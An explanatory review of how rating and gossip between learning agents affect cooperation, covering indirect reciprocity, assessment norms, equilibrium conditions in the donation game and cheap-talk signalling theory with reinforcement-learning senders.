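# Rating and gossip between learning agents: when judging others changes how they treat you

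## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and reputation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. In some of these systems, agents can also judge one another by giving a score or label, or by sending a sentence to a third agent. Research on such systems overlaps with older game theory on reputation, which explains how strangers can come to help one another even though each would do better in the short run by refusing. Researchers in both fields study whether an agent can improve how others later treat it by judging them.

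Suppose agent A needs help from agent B. If B helps, B loses one point and A gains five. B refuses, and A tells agent C. Sending this message doesn't directly change A's score. C may now refuse to help B, which hurts B, but it is less clear whether A gains. B may learn that refusing A leads to bad reports, and start to help. But C may also ignore the message, or B may end up with fewer points while A's score stays the same.

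A's message is a rating, meaning any signal by which one agent judges another's conduct. A is the rater, B is the target and C is the audience. The message is also gossip, because it goes to a third party while B is absent. Research on human gossip, such as *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, uses the word for positive, negative or neutral information about absent people. Game theorists would call the message cheap talk, because it binds no one and does not itself change any payoff, including the sender's. Cheap talk has no built-in meaning, so agents that start from random behaviour must first learn to treat "bad" as bad. B's reputation is the summary of such ratings that others consult before they deal with B.

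### Reinforcement learning with several learners

At each step, a reinforcement learner receives an observation (say, the reputation of the agent it has just met), chooses an action (help or refuse) and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually as probabilities. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form of this sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor matters a great deal for ratings because any reward from rating another agent comes later, if at all. Five points that arrive ten steps from now are worth 1.74 points today to an agent with γ = 0.9, and less than a hundredth of a point to an agent with γ = 0.5.

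Algorithms differ in what they adjust. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the discounted return that it expects after action a in situation s. After every step it moves the relevant entry a little way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best entry for the next situation. It then mostly picks the action with the highest entry and now and then tries one at random. A policy-gradient learner changes the parameters θ of the policy directly, in the direction

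∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where J is the expected return and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Put roughly, the learner samples some behaviour and makes each action more likely the better the return that followed it.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. Other learners break that assumption because, as Du and colleagues explain, each improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for the others. For example, A may try sending reports early in training, when C still acts at random. The reports have no effect, so A's estimates of their value drop to nothing and A stops sending them. If C later becomes ready to act on reports, none arrive. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*,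 dealt with part of this problem by emptying each agent's memory after every episode, so that agents never learned from the others' outdated behaviour. But each agent still calculates as if the others will keep behaving as they do now, which makes refusing to help look better than it is.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version reputation researchers use, two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b, with b larger than c. The table gives the row agent's payoffs, with figures for b = 5 and c = 1.

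| | Other agent helps | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| **Refuses** | b = 5 | 0 |

An agent earns one point more by refusing, whatever the other agent does. If both refuse, they earn nothing, whereas helping each other would have earned each of them four points. The donation game is one half of this situation. A donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gets b, and the recipient decides nothing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is very close to the story of A and B. The donor may give any share from nothing to everything, and the recipient then attaches a number between 0 and 1 to the donor's record. The recipient earns no reward from that number.

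As the table suggests, mutual defection is the only outcome of a one-shot donation game in which each agent's action is its best reply. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that this holds for learning agents however often they explore. They also find that Q-learners that begin with optimistic estimates can settle into frequent cooperation if the share of random choices stays below 1 − √(c/b), about 55 per cent at the payoffs above. These agents cooperate because they have tried defection too seldom to value it correctly, not because they have an incentive to cooperate. Cooperation in a simulation is therefore not, on its own, evidence that reputation caused it.

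### Direct and indirect reciprocity

When the same two agents keep meeting, each can make its help depend on what the other did before, so an agent that refuses to help now can lose help later. This is direct reciprocity. Geng and colleagues worked out when it survives among learners that remember only the previous round. "Win-stay, lose-shift" held up best in their simulations. It cooperates after both agents did the same thing and defects after they did different things, and it is stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c), or 0.25 in the example. Tit-for-tat, a more famous strategy that copies the other agent's last move, is not an equilibrium. A sufficiently patient learner facing a tit-for-tat player does best by helping unconditionally, so it drifts away from tit-for-tat.

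In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone who has helped others and receives help from third parties in turn, so the same two agents need not meet again. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on what individuals remember of one another and indirect reciprocity as relying on what the group remembers.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) started the modern theory with the model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every player has a public score that starts at zero. A donor who helps gains a point, and a donor who refuses loses one. Each player has a threshold k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. One simulation had 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player had an average of 2.5 encounters per generation, almost never with the same partner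 twice, and left offspring in proportion to its payoff. After 166 generations, every player used k = 0 and so helped anyone whose score was zero or higher.

Cooperation was more fragile when only some players saw each encounter. In a second set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each one, and cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and only 18 per cent in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund also showed that indirect reciprocity can be stable only if q, the probability of knowing a partner's score, exceeds c/b.

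Geng and colleagues obtain almost the same inequality, γq > c/b, for reinforcement learners. An agent that refuses to help saves c now, but its label turns bad. If the next partner sees the label, which happens with probability q, the agent loses b one step later. Helping is therefore better when the discounted loss γqb is larger than c. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners must know the label at least about 22 per cent of the time.

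### Three assessment rules

So far we have assumed that helping is good and refusing is bad. An assessment rule, also called a social norm in this literature, turns an observed action into a rating. Whether cooperation lasts depends on which rule is used.

In the simplest form of image scoring, a donor who helps is good and a donor who refuses is bad, whoever the recipient is. Standing, an older idea from the economist Robert Sugden, also depends on the recipient. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) defines good standing recursively, as having cooperated or having defected against someone in bad standing. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a stricter rule, under which helping a bad agent makes the helper bad too.

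The three rules can be compared on one short sequence. All agents start out good, and B's refusal of A comes first.

| Action | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses A | B is bad | B is bad | B is bad |
| C refuses B | C is bad | C is good | C is good |
| D helps B | D is good | D is good | D is bad |
| E refuses D | E is bad | E is bad | E is good |

C's case shows the flaw in image scoring, because C lost its good reputation by punishing an agent that deserved it. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged this problem in their first paper. The last row shows how one disagreement leads to another. Under stern judging, D gets a bad reputation for helping B, so E can refuse to help D and keep a good one.

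Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, supply the mathematics that turns this flaw into a proof. They first ask what a good label is worth. If agents help the good and refuse the bad, and the rule ignores the donor's own earlier label, the answer is exactly b. An agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, so on average it receives once before it next acts as donor and earns a new label. Now let R(C) and R(D) be the probabilities that helping and refusing earn a good label in a given situation. A pattern of behaviour is stable against every deviation only if

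[R(C) − R(D)] · b > c wherever it prescribes help, and
[R(C) − R(D)] · b < c wherever it prescribes refusal.

When errors are rare, the bracket is close to 1 under all three rules if the recipient is good, so helping is the better choice. If the recipient is bad, the bracket is about 0 under standing and about −1 under stern judging, so refusing is better. Under image scoring, the bracket is 1 for bad recipients too, so b would have to be both larger and smaller than c for it to be best to help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

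Under image scoring, helping a bad agent raises the helper's score as much as helping a good one, so an agent has no selfish reason to refuse anyone who may not deserve help. As a result, in Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, unconditional helpers spread by chance, defectors then exploit them, and the population cycles. Geng and colleagues' stability result for image scoring does not contradict this, because their learners were required to refuse bad recipients and could choose only how to treat good ones.

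### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched for stable rules in 2004 and 2006. In their model, an assessment rule could depend on the donor's label, the recipient's label and the action, and a behaviour rule could depend on the two labels. This gives 256 assessment rules and 16 behaviour rules, or 4,096 pairs, as *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) recounts. Eight of these pairs, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation high and are stable against every other behaviour rule.

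Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that the eight rules share. Good agents help good agents and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad. A good agent may refuse a bad one without losing its label, and a bad agent can recover its good label by helping a good one. Standing and stern judging satisfy all four principles, but image scoring fails the third. The eight rules differ only in how they rate a good agent that helps a bad one, and how they rate help and refusal between two bad agents. These three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations, all of which work.

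Stability means that a cooperative population stays cooperative, but it doesn't guarantee that learners will reach cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues imposed stern judging on ten Q-learners from outside. At a benefit five times the cost, it barely outperformed an ineffective rule, and even at ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict about 70 per cent cooperation at the lower ratio. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, by contrast, learners that begin as pure defectors can reach each of the leading eight. One difference that probably matters is that Geng's learners observe their own label as well as their partner's. The Q-tables of Anastassacos and colleagues had entries only for the partner's label, so an agent's next observation did not show how its last action had affected its own label.

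### Being rated and giving ratings

The table of ratings has entries only for agents that gave or refused help. A, the agent that B refused at the start, has no entry, and would have none even if it had reported B to the whole population.

Most of the theory is about how the prospect of a rating changes the target's behaviour, and it treats the judging as a fixed part of the environment. Glynatsi and colleagues state explicitly that the population in their model shares a single assessment rule that no individual can alter, so they need to consider only deviants that act differently, not ones that judge differently. In such a model a good label is worth b, but the model assigns no payoff to having called B bad rather than good.

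The models also tend to make A's report unnecessary, because they mostly assume that everyone holds the same opinion of B. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) calls this public reputation. A can tell C something new only when reputation is private, meaning that each agent keeps its own opinion. A full description of the group then needs a matrix of who thinks what of whom.

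Lin and colleagues hold the rest of the population fixed and let a single learner choose both how to act and how to rate, solely to maximize its own return. A rating earns the learner nothing directly, so it is worth sending only if it changes what some agent later does.

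## How a rating can come back to the agent that gave it

A's report about B could bring A more help in four ways. B may respond to the report itself, an audience may treat B worse because of it, readers may use the information in a way that benefits A, and others may change their opinion of A for making the report.

Some agents' rewards depend on how others rate them. Suppose B's designers subtract two points whenever another agent calls it bad. If B refuses to help A and A calls it bad, B saves one point but loses two, so it learns to help, even if no third agent ever hears A's rating. Ratings can also change what B learns without changing its reward, for example if B trains on them as corrections.

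Without such a design, B has no reason to avoid a bad rating unless an audience acts on it. If C refuses B because of A's report, B loses out, and after enough of these losses B learns that refusing A leads to them.

A rating may also be useful to its readers without giving anyone a reason to behave better. C saves a point by not helping B, but A gains nothing from that unless A has a stake in how C does. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* bases its analysis on such stakes, relating a gossiper's honesty to how closely its interests are tied to those of the receiver and the target. B can also read the rating. If B meant to help but misjudged what A needed, a bad rating corrects the mistake. If B refused in order to save a point, there is no mistake to correct, because B already knew it wasn't helping.

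Finally, others may judge A by its ratings. They may trust A more after an accurate warning, or avoid it after a false one. Even an honest rating can hurt the rater. Gossip is an easy way to punish someone, but, as *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out, it is risky if the target finds out who spoke. People seem to allow for this risk. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, 309 members of a Dutch community sample recorded 5,284 occasions over ten days on which they sent or received gossip. Senders tended to share it in ways that kept the risk of retaliation low.

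### The rater's gain as a sum over other agents

All four cases fit one formula. Let φ be A's rating rule, which fixes how likely A is to call an agent good or bad after each action. Let βⱼ be the behaviour of another agent j, meaning how likely it is to help each of the others. This behaviour can change at once, because j's policy responds to what it reads, or slowly, because j learns from what follows. If A's own helping stays the same, a small change in the rating rule changes A's expected return J by

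dJ/dφ = ∂J/∂φ + Σⱼ (dβⱼ/dφ) · (∂J/∂βⱼ).

The first term is A's gain or loss from the act of rating, which is zero if ratings are cheap talk. Each term in the sum is for one other agent, and is the effect of A's rule on that agent's behaviour multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on A.

Suppose A starts to report every refusal. C becomes 50 percentage points more likely to refuse B. After some experience of this, B becomes 40 percentage points more likely to help A when they next meet. C's term is 0.5 × 0, because A neither gains nor loses when C refuses B. B's term is 0.4 × 5, or two points before discounting, because B's help is worth five points to A. All of A's gain therefore comes from B, although B would not have changed without C. The increase of 40 percentage points is a product of how much the reports change C and how much C's refusals change B, so A gains nothing if either effect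 is zero.

The effect of the rule on agent j is zero if ratings don't reach j, if j ignores them, or if j would act the same whatever it read. The effect of j on A is zero if j can never again help or harm A. A's report may ruin B, but if the two never meet again and nobody else changes how they treat A, the report doesn't affect A. Some terms can also be negative, as when B retaliates.

Even if A's reports make B much more helpful, A may gain little. In a group of 101 agents that meet at random, B makes only one in a hundred of its donations to A, so if the reports teach B to help everybody, A receives one per cent of the benefit and the other 99 agents get the rest without reporting anything. A gains much more if B becomes more helpful to A in particular, but for that B needs information that A reports.

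### When an audience can sustain cooperation

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when an audience is enough to make selfish agents help one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues needed the results for ALIGN, a system of language-model agents that gossip, but the mathematics applies to any agents that maximize their own discounted return. Each round of their game randomly pairs donors with recipients. Everyone switches roles in the next round, and no two agents meet twice, so no agent can directly repay or punish another.

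They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour at any point, including after events that would never happen if everyone kept to the plan. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. They proved four results.

| Length of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Everyone | No |
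| No last round | Only donor and recipient | No |
| No last round | Everyone | Yes, if γ ≥ c/b |
| No last round | The recipient, who then sends a public message | Yes, if γ ≥ c/b |

Perfectly rational agents won't cooperate in any round if they know which round is last. In the last round, a donor has nothing to gain from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. In the round before, donors know that everyone will refuse next time whatever they do now, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. No rating system can prevent this, because the result holds even if every agent sees everything.

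In the private case, B's later partners don't know whether it helped A, so they can't treat it differently. B therefore gets the same future return either way, minus c if it helps. This argument leaves out the possibility that after B's refusal, A might refuse its own next recipient, who might refuse the next, until the chain of refusals reaches B. This could deter B in a small population. But if the game never ends and no pair meets twice, the supply of partners must be unlimited, and the chain has practically no chance of returning to B.

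The condition γ ≥ c/b follows from the way the roles alternate. Suppose everyone sees every action, and all agents help until somebody refuses, after which nobody ever helps again. B is now a donor. If it helps, it pays c now, receives b one step later, pays c again the step after that, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If B refuses, it gets zero now and from then on. Helping is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor γ must be at least 0.2. At γ = 0.9, helping is worth (4.5 − 1)/(1 − 0.81), or about 18.4 points.

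With gossip, only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it sends a message to everyone. If all messages are true, the public knows as much as before, so the condition is the same. But the punishment has to change, because if one bad report ended all cooperation, A would lose out too and would rather hide B's refusal than report it. Zhu and colleagues therefore have donors permanently refuse any agent that has been reported for refusing, while still helping the others.

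Read literally, this strategy has the same flaw as image scoring. If C refuses B after A's report, as the strategy requires, B truthfully reports the refusal and C loses all future help. Helping B is worth 18.4 points to C overall, so C would help and B would escape punishment. The natural fix is to rate donors by the rule that *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* calls simple standing. Since all messages are public, everyone can check that B was already in bad standing when C refused it, so C isn't punished for refusing, and the result still holds under the same condition on γ.

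Even with gossip, everyone refusing to help remains an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. If no donor pays attention to reports, a good reputation brings no help, so no agent has a reason to earn one or to be the first to reward one. Zhu and colleagues note that cooperation also collapses if recipients send untruthful messages. Cooperation is therefore possible when γ ≥ c/b, but agents that start without a shared understanding of the messages may not reach it.

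### How often a report has to get through

So far, everyone has heard and believed every report. Suppose instead that the population hears and believes a report of a refusal with probability q, and that nobody reports an agent that helped. As before, b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, so B saves one point by refusing A.

The first case is a mild punishment, in which B loses only its next donation, worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points now. The condition of Geng and colleagues still applies, but q here is the chance that a report gets through. The condition requires 4.5q to be at least 1, so q must be at least about 0.22.

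Now suppose that B loses all future donations. In the next round B would be a recipient, and in good standing it could look forward to

5 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 − … = (5 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 4.1/0.19 ≈ 21.6 points.

An agent that nobody helps has no reason to help anyone, so its future is worth zero. B chooses one step earlier, so the loss at that point is 0.9 × 21.6 ≈ 19.4 points. B helps if 19.4q is at least 1, so q must be at least about 0.05. The general condition is q ≥ c(1 − γ²)/[γ(b − γc)]. The condition stays the same if B can also plan to refuse every time until a report gets through, because at the threshold that plan earns 18.4 points, the same as always helping.

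When q = 1, both conditions reduce to γ ≥ c/b. A longer punishment makes cooperation easier only when some reports fail, because the larger loss can then offset the lower chance of being punished.

The figure of 0.05 also assumes that a report reaches either everyone or no one, so B loses everything when one gets through. Suppose q is instead the fixed share of agents that listen to reports, while the rest never do. Once B has a bad reputation, it can refuse to help from then on and still receive donations from the agents that don't listen. This earns it 4.5(1 − q)/0.19, or about 23.7(1 − q) points, compared with 18.4 for helping. B now helps only if q is at least 0.22, so permanent exclusion works no better than the loss of one donation.

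How gossip spreads may therefore matter as much as how severe the punishment is. Majewski and Giardini (2025) object in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* that many models assume near-perfect information or let gossip spread like a broadcast. In their simulations, gossip spreads locally through a network, and cooperators have trouble identifying defectors.

Audiences also need some way to act on what they hear. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) simulated groups playing a public goods game, in which members decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits the whole group. Between rounds, agents exchanged gossip, and each group could fill some of its places with agents of good reputation. In groups of four with plenty of gossip, cooperation declined as more places became permanent, and disappeared when all four were.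 Agents could still learn who the defectors were but had no way to exclude them.

Gossip from disreputable agents was useful. When Giardini and Vilone allowed only agents that thought well of each other to exchange information, cooperation fell faster as groups became less free to choose their members. Agents that ignore all gossip from those with bad reputations also miss the reports that are true.

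False accusations also weaken B's incentive to help. If B has a probability f of getting a believed bad report even when it helps, refusing raises that probability by only q − f. Under the mild punishment, B helps when 4.5(q − f) is at least 1. If a rater calls everyone bad, B has no reason to help, however many agents believe the rater.

In this calculation a missed defector and a wrongly accused helper do equal damage, but in Giardini and Vilone's simulations they did not. In groups of four, cooperators survived even when listeners mistook good reports for bad ones almost half the time. The opposite mistake did more harm because it let defectors into groups. The difference probably comes from partner choice, since a group that turns away a cooperator can find another one, while a group that admits a defector suffers the harm it does. These errors were random, though, and raters who lie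 would choose whom to accuse.

Among people who know one another, gossip may often influence those who hear it. Receivers in the diary study *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* overwhelmingly believed what they heard. When gossip improved their view of the target, they reported stronger intentions to help that person and weaker intentions to avoid them. The diaries don't show how often people acted on these intentions.

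### Why the report itself earns nothing

After B refuses A in the game of Zhu and colleagues, A will never meet B again. A's future donors will look at what others have reported about A, which doesn't include A's message about B. A therefore earns the same whether it tells the truth, lies or stays silent.

Zhu and colleagues use this indifference to show that honest reporting is compatible with equilibrium, since A can't gain by lying. But A gains nothing by telling the truth either, so if sending a message took a hundredth of a point from A, A would keep quiet. B would foresee this and refuse, and cooperation would break down.

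A's gain comes earlier, when B helps because it expects to be reported if it refuses. That help gives A five points. If A privately decided never to report anyone, B would still help because it would have no way of knowing. In the formula above, a report sent after the act adds nothing through any agent, but a reporting rule that B knows about in advance can raise B's probability of helping from zero to one, which is worth five points to A in that round.

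An agent that learns by trial and error loses no reward of its own when it tries staying silent, so training does not correct the silence. If many raters drift toward silence, fewer refusals lead to reports and q falls. Once q is below the threshold, agents do better by refusing, and no single rater can then restore cooperation by reporting more.

A would have a selfish reason to keep reporting if its past reports affected what later donors expected of it. The public log in ALIGN records who sent each message, so donors could in principle look up how A has treated others who refused it. But in the proof's equilibrium, donors consult only the reports about A.

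### Known gossipers get better treatment

In *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024), Pan, Hsiao, Nau and Gelfand simulated a population in which some agents gossip and the others know who they are, and asked whether gossipers would do better. They argue that reputations matter more when gossip spreads them, so agents treat gossipers well to get a good name, and this better treatment allows gossipers to multiply.

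Pan (2021), in *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the details of an earlier version of the model. It has 200 agents in a network, each with about 20 neighbours. An agent either always gossips or never does, and everyone knows which. Agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each agent follows one of six strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators always help, and unconditional defectors never do.
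- Virtuous agents help unless they expect the other agent to refuse.
- Exploitive agents help only those whose own behaviour they believe depends on reputation, and take advantage of everyone else.
- Opportunists help gossipers and refuse everyone else.
- Reverse opportunists help only non-gossipers. Pan included them so that the design would not favour gossipers from the start.

Each agent keeps a private estimate of every other agent's strategy and updates it after playing with that agent or hearing gossip about it. A gossiper tells a neighbour what it believes about two agents they both know, and how sure it is. A belief held with 90 per cent confidence influences the listener about seven times as much as one held with 50 per cent. In each round, about 20 agents start a game, there are 2,000 conversations, and two agents may change strategy. Each of those two usually compares itself with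 a random neighbour, and the better the neighbour has done, the more likely the agent is to copy its strategy.

Gossipers benefit from gossiping because of opportunists. When an opportunist meets a gossiper, it helps the gossiper, who records it as virtuous and tells other agents. This rating benefits the opportunist because exploitive agents help agents they think are virtuous but refuse known opportunists. The gossiper gets three points from the opportunist's help that a non-gossiper would not have received.

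CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a research brief on the published version, gives the main figures, averaged over 30 runs. About 90 per cent of agents ended up as gossipers and 78 per cent cooperated. Exploitive agents made up 57 per cent of the population and opportunists 18 per cent. For a rough estimate of the gossiper's advantage, suppose that 18 per cent of its partners are opportunists and that they and the gossiper help each other. The gossiper then earns two points in each of those games, which averages 0.36 points across all its games, while a non-gossiper earns nothing from opportunists if both sides refuse to help.

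In the most informative simulations, Pan removed parts of this mechanism. Without opportunists or reverse opportunists, gossip still made agents' beliefs more accurate and raised cooperation. But agents that never gossiped benefited from the information too, so gossipers did no better than anyone else, and their share stayed at the 50 per cent expected by chance. When gossiping reduced an agent's payoff even slightly, the number of gossipers dropped sharply.

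Pan then added the two missing strategies and switched the remaining parts on and off. In some runs, agents had no conversations. In others, opportunists still favoured gossipers but could not hide what they were, so helping a gossiper no longer earned them a virtuous reputation. Gossipers came to dominate, at 89.69 per cent of the population, only when agents talked and opportunists could earn a good reputation by helping gossipers. Under those conditions, a substantial share of gossipers survived even when gossiping lowered their payoff. Opportunists' deception made agents' beliefs about one another less accurate. Cooperation still rose, because opportunists surrounded by gossipers had to help most of the time.

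The result held for many network structures and frequencies of interaction. But if listeners gave confident and unconfident gossip similar weight, gossip made beliefs worse and gossipers did not spread. Gossipers also failed to spread when agents changed strategy often, because an agent then had too little time to benefit from its reputation.

Some of the assumptions matter more for learning agents. The model assumes that everyone knows for certain who gossips, which removes the problem that A had in the game of Zhu and colleagues. An agent labeled a gossiper would get the same treatment even if it never spoke. Gossipers in the model also always pass on what they believe, so none of them can use a feared reputation to spread lies. And the strategy of helping only gossipers is available to copy from the start, whereas a reinforcement learner would have to discover it. To do that, it would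 need an observation that shows who gossips and enough experience to connect helping gossipers with later rewards.

In *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?* (Gilson, 2024), co-author Michele Gelfand says she expects known gossipers to benefit only if they also have a reputation for being accurate. This is plausible, but the model in Pan's thesis cannot test it because its agents form beliefs about how others cooperate, not about how reliably they gossip.

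Some evidence from people supports the first half of the mechanism. Pan cites an experiment by Jared Piazza and Jesse Bering in which participants cooperated more if they knew a third party would hear about their behaviour. This doesn't imply that people treat known gossipers better than others, or that gossipers benefit overall once their targets have had a chance to retaliate.

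## Costless messages: when learners come to heed them

So far, the share of the audience that believes a report has been a fixed number. When the audience learns by trial and error, that share depends on training. At the start, C has no reason to treat "bad" as a warning, and A has no reason to use the word accurately. Whether they come to use it in the same way depends on how much their interests align and on how each learns.

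*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends the receiver a cheap-talk message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When A rates B to C, A is the sender and C is the receiver, and A knows how B behaves because it has dealt with B.

### Why agents can always ignore messages

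Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example with two equally likely states. The sender sees the state, and the receiver has to choose the action that matches it. Both earn one point for a match and nothing otherwise. For instance, the sender A may know whether B is reliable, and A and the receiver C may both gain if C works with B only when B is reliable. Without messages, C has to guess, so A and C each earn half a point on average. If A has one word for "reliable" and another for "unreliable", and C acts on them, both earn a full point every time.

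The same game also has an equilibrium in which talking achieves nothing. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's message does not depend on what it knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. If C ignores A, then A earns the same whatever it sends, so it may as well choose its messages at random. If A chooses its messages at random, C can't do better than ignore them. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. This argument holds whatever the two agents want, so a babbling equilibrium exists even when both would gain a lot from talking.

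Because the words have no built-in meaning, a pair that uses "bad" for reliable partners earns as much as a pair that uses "good", and pairs that trained separately will often fail to understand each other. Garrido-Merchán also points out that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to one of the game's equilibria, and that a larger vocabulary would not help.

### How a conflict of interest blurs the message

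Suppose B's reliability is a number θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A knows θ. C chooses a number y, how much to entrust to B, and its loss is (y − θ)², so it does best when y equals θ. A is B's friend and would like C to trust B slightly more than B deserves, so A's loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is A's bias. C knows b.

With b = 0.1, exact reports can't last. If C believed A's numbers, A would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. C would then do better to subtract 0.1 from everything A reported, and A would in turn do better to report 0.7.

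A vaguer report can last. If A sends "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, C responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When θ is exactly 0.3, A would like C to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. A prefers the response to "low" when θ is lower than that and the response to "high" when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie, even though it is biased.

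More than two words are possible when the bias is smaller. A must be indifferent at every boundary between two intervals, and this makes each interval longer by 4b than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, their total length is Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). The total has to be 1 and ℓ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The table shows the most detailed equilibrium for several biases. The last column compares C's average squared error with the error it would make without any message.

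| A's bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Reduction in C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

Sobel and Crawford proved that, under much more general assumptions, the sender still reports only which interval contains the truth in equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. The equilibrium with a single interval is babbling, where messages carry no information, so even agents with a small bias may communicate in less detail than their interests allow.

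A's bias doesn't get B any extra trust on average. With b = 0.1, C chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as it would choose if A sent nothing. The bias only makes the reports vaguer, which hurts A as much as C. This holds only if C knows how biased A is. If A's friendship with B were secret, A could raise B's average treatment until C found out.

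The kind of bias also determines which rating is more precise. When A is B's friend and sends "low", C learns that B is in the bottom 30 per cent, while "high" covers everything else. If A were hostile to B by the same amount, the boundary would move to 0.7, and "high" would be the more precise rating.

### What a rater knows and what it wants

In the donation game, A knows whether B helped it, and C doesn't. This information is useful to C only if it affects C's best action. In a single round it doesn't, because C saves one point by refusing B whatever B did to A. C needs another reason to use the information, such as having to choose a partner for a longer collaboration, or having a reputation of its own that suffers if it refuses the wrong agent.

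A must also want C to respond differently in the two cases. If A and B compete for C's help, A gains whenever C refuses B. If the word "bad" made C even slightly less likely to help B, A would send it every time. The word would then carry no information about what B did, and C would learn to ignore it. So no informative equilibrium exists, even though A knows exactly what C wants to know.

A and C's interests agree much better if A expects to need B again. A then wants C to help B if B helped and refuse B if it didn't, because this teaches B to help. C wants the same if it gains from dealing with helpful agents and loses from dealing with unhelpful ones. But A may want C to shun B for a single lapse that C would rather forgive. In that case, Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests that ratings will distinguish only broad categories of behaviour. Agents that share a single team reward have no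 such conflict.

In the gossip game of Zhu and colleagues, A is indifferent to what it reports, so both honest and random reports are compatible with equilibrium. How A learns determines which kind it ends up sending.

### A sender that learns by reinforcement

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational sender with a Q-learner. The state is one of K evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the sender has K possible messages. Its Q-table has an entry for each message in each state, and it sometimes sends a message at random. The message does not affect the next state, so in the main model the Q-values reflect only the immediate payoff.

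The receiver in this model knows the sender's current policy in every round, so it does not need to learn. It works out what each message implies about the state and chooses the action that is best for itself on average. It does not try to train the sender. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb that suggests prices to its hosts. The hosts may adapt to the algorithm faster than it changes, and no single host can influence it much.

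When the sender has no bias, babbling does not last. Suppose the sender starts by choosing messages at random, and by chance uses one of them slightly more often when the state is high. The receiver learns to respond to that message with an action slightly above 0.5. This response suits high states better and low states worse, so the sender learns to use the message more in high states and less in low ones. The receiver's response then rises further, which strengthens the sender's pattern.

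Calvano and colleagues prove that whenever the sender's policy settles, the messages provide at least a minimum share of the benefit of full information. This minimum is 98 per cent with 21 states and approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. All 1,000 of their simulations from a babbling start settled, with the messages providing between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible benefit.

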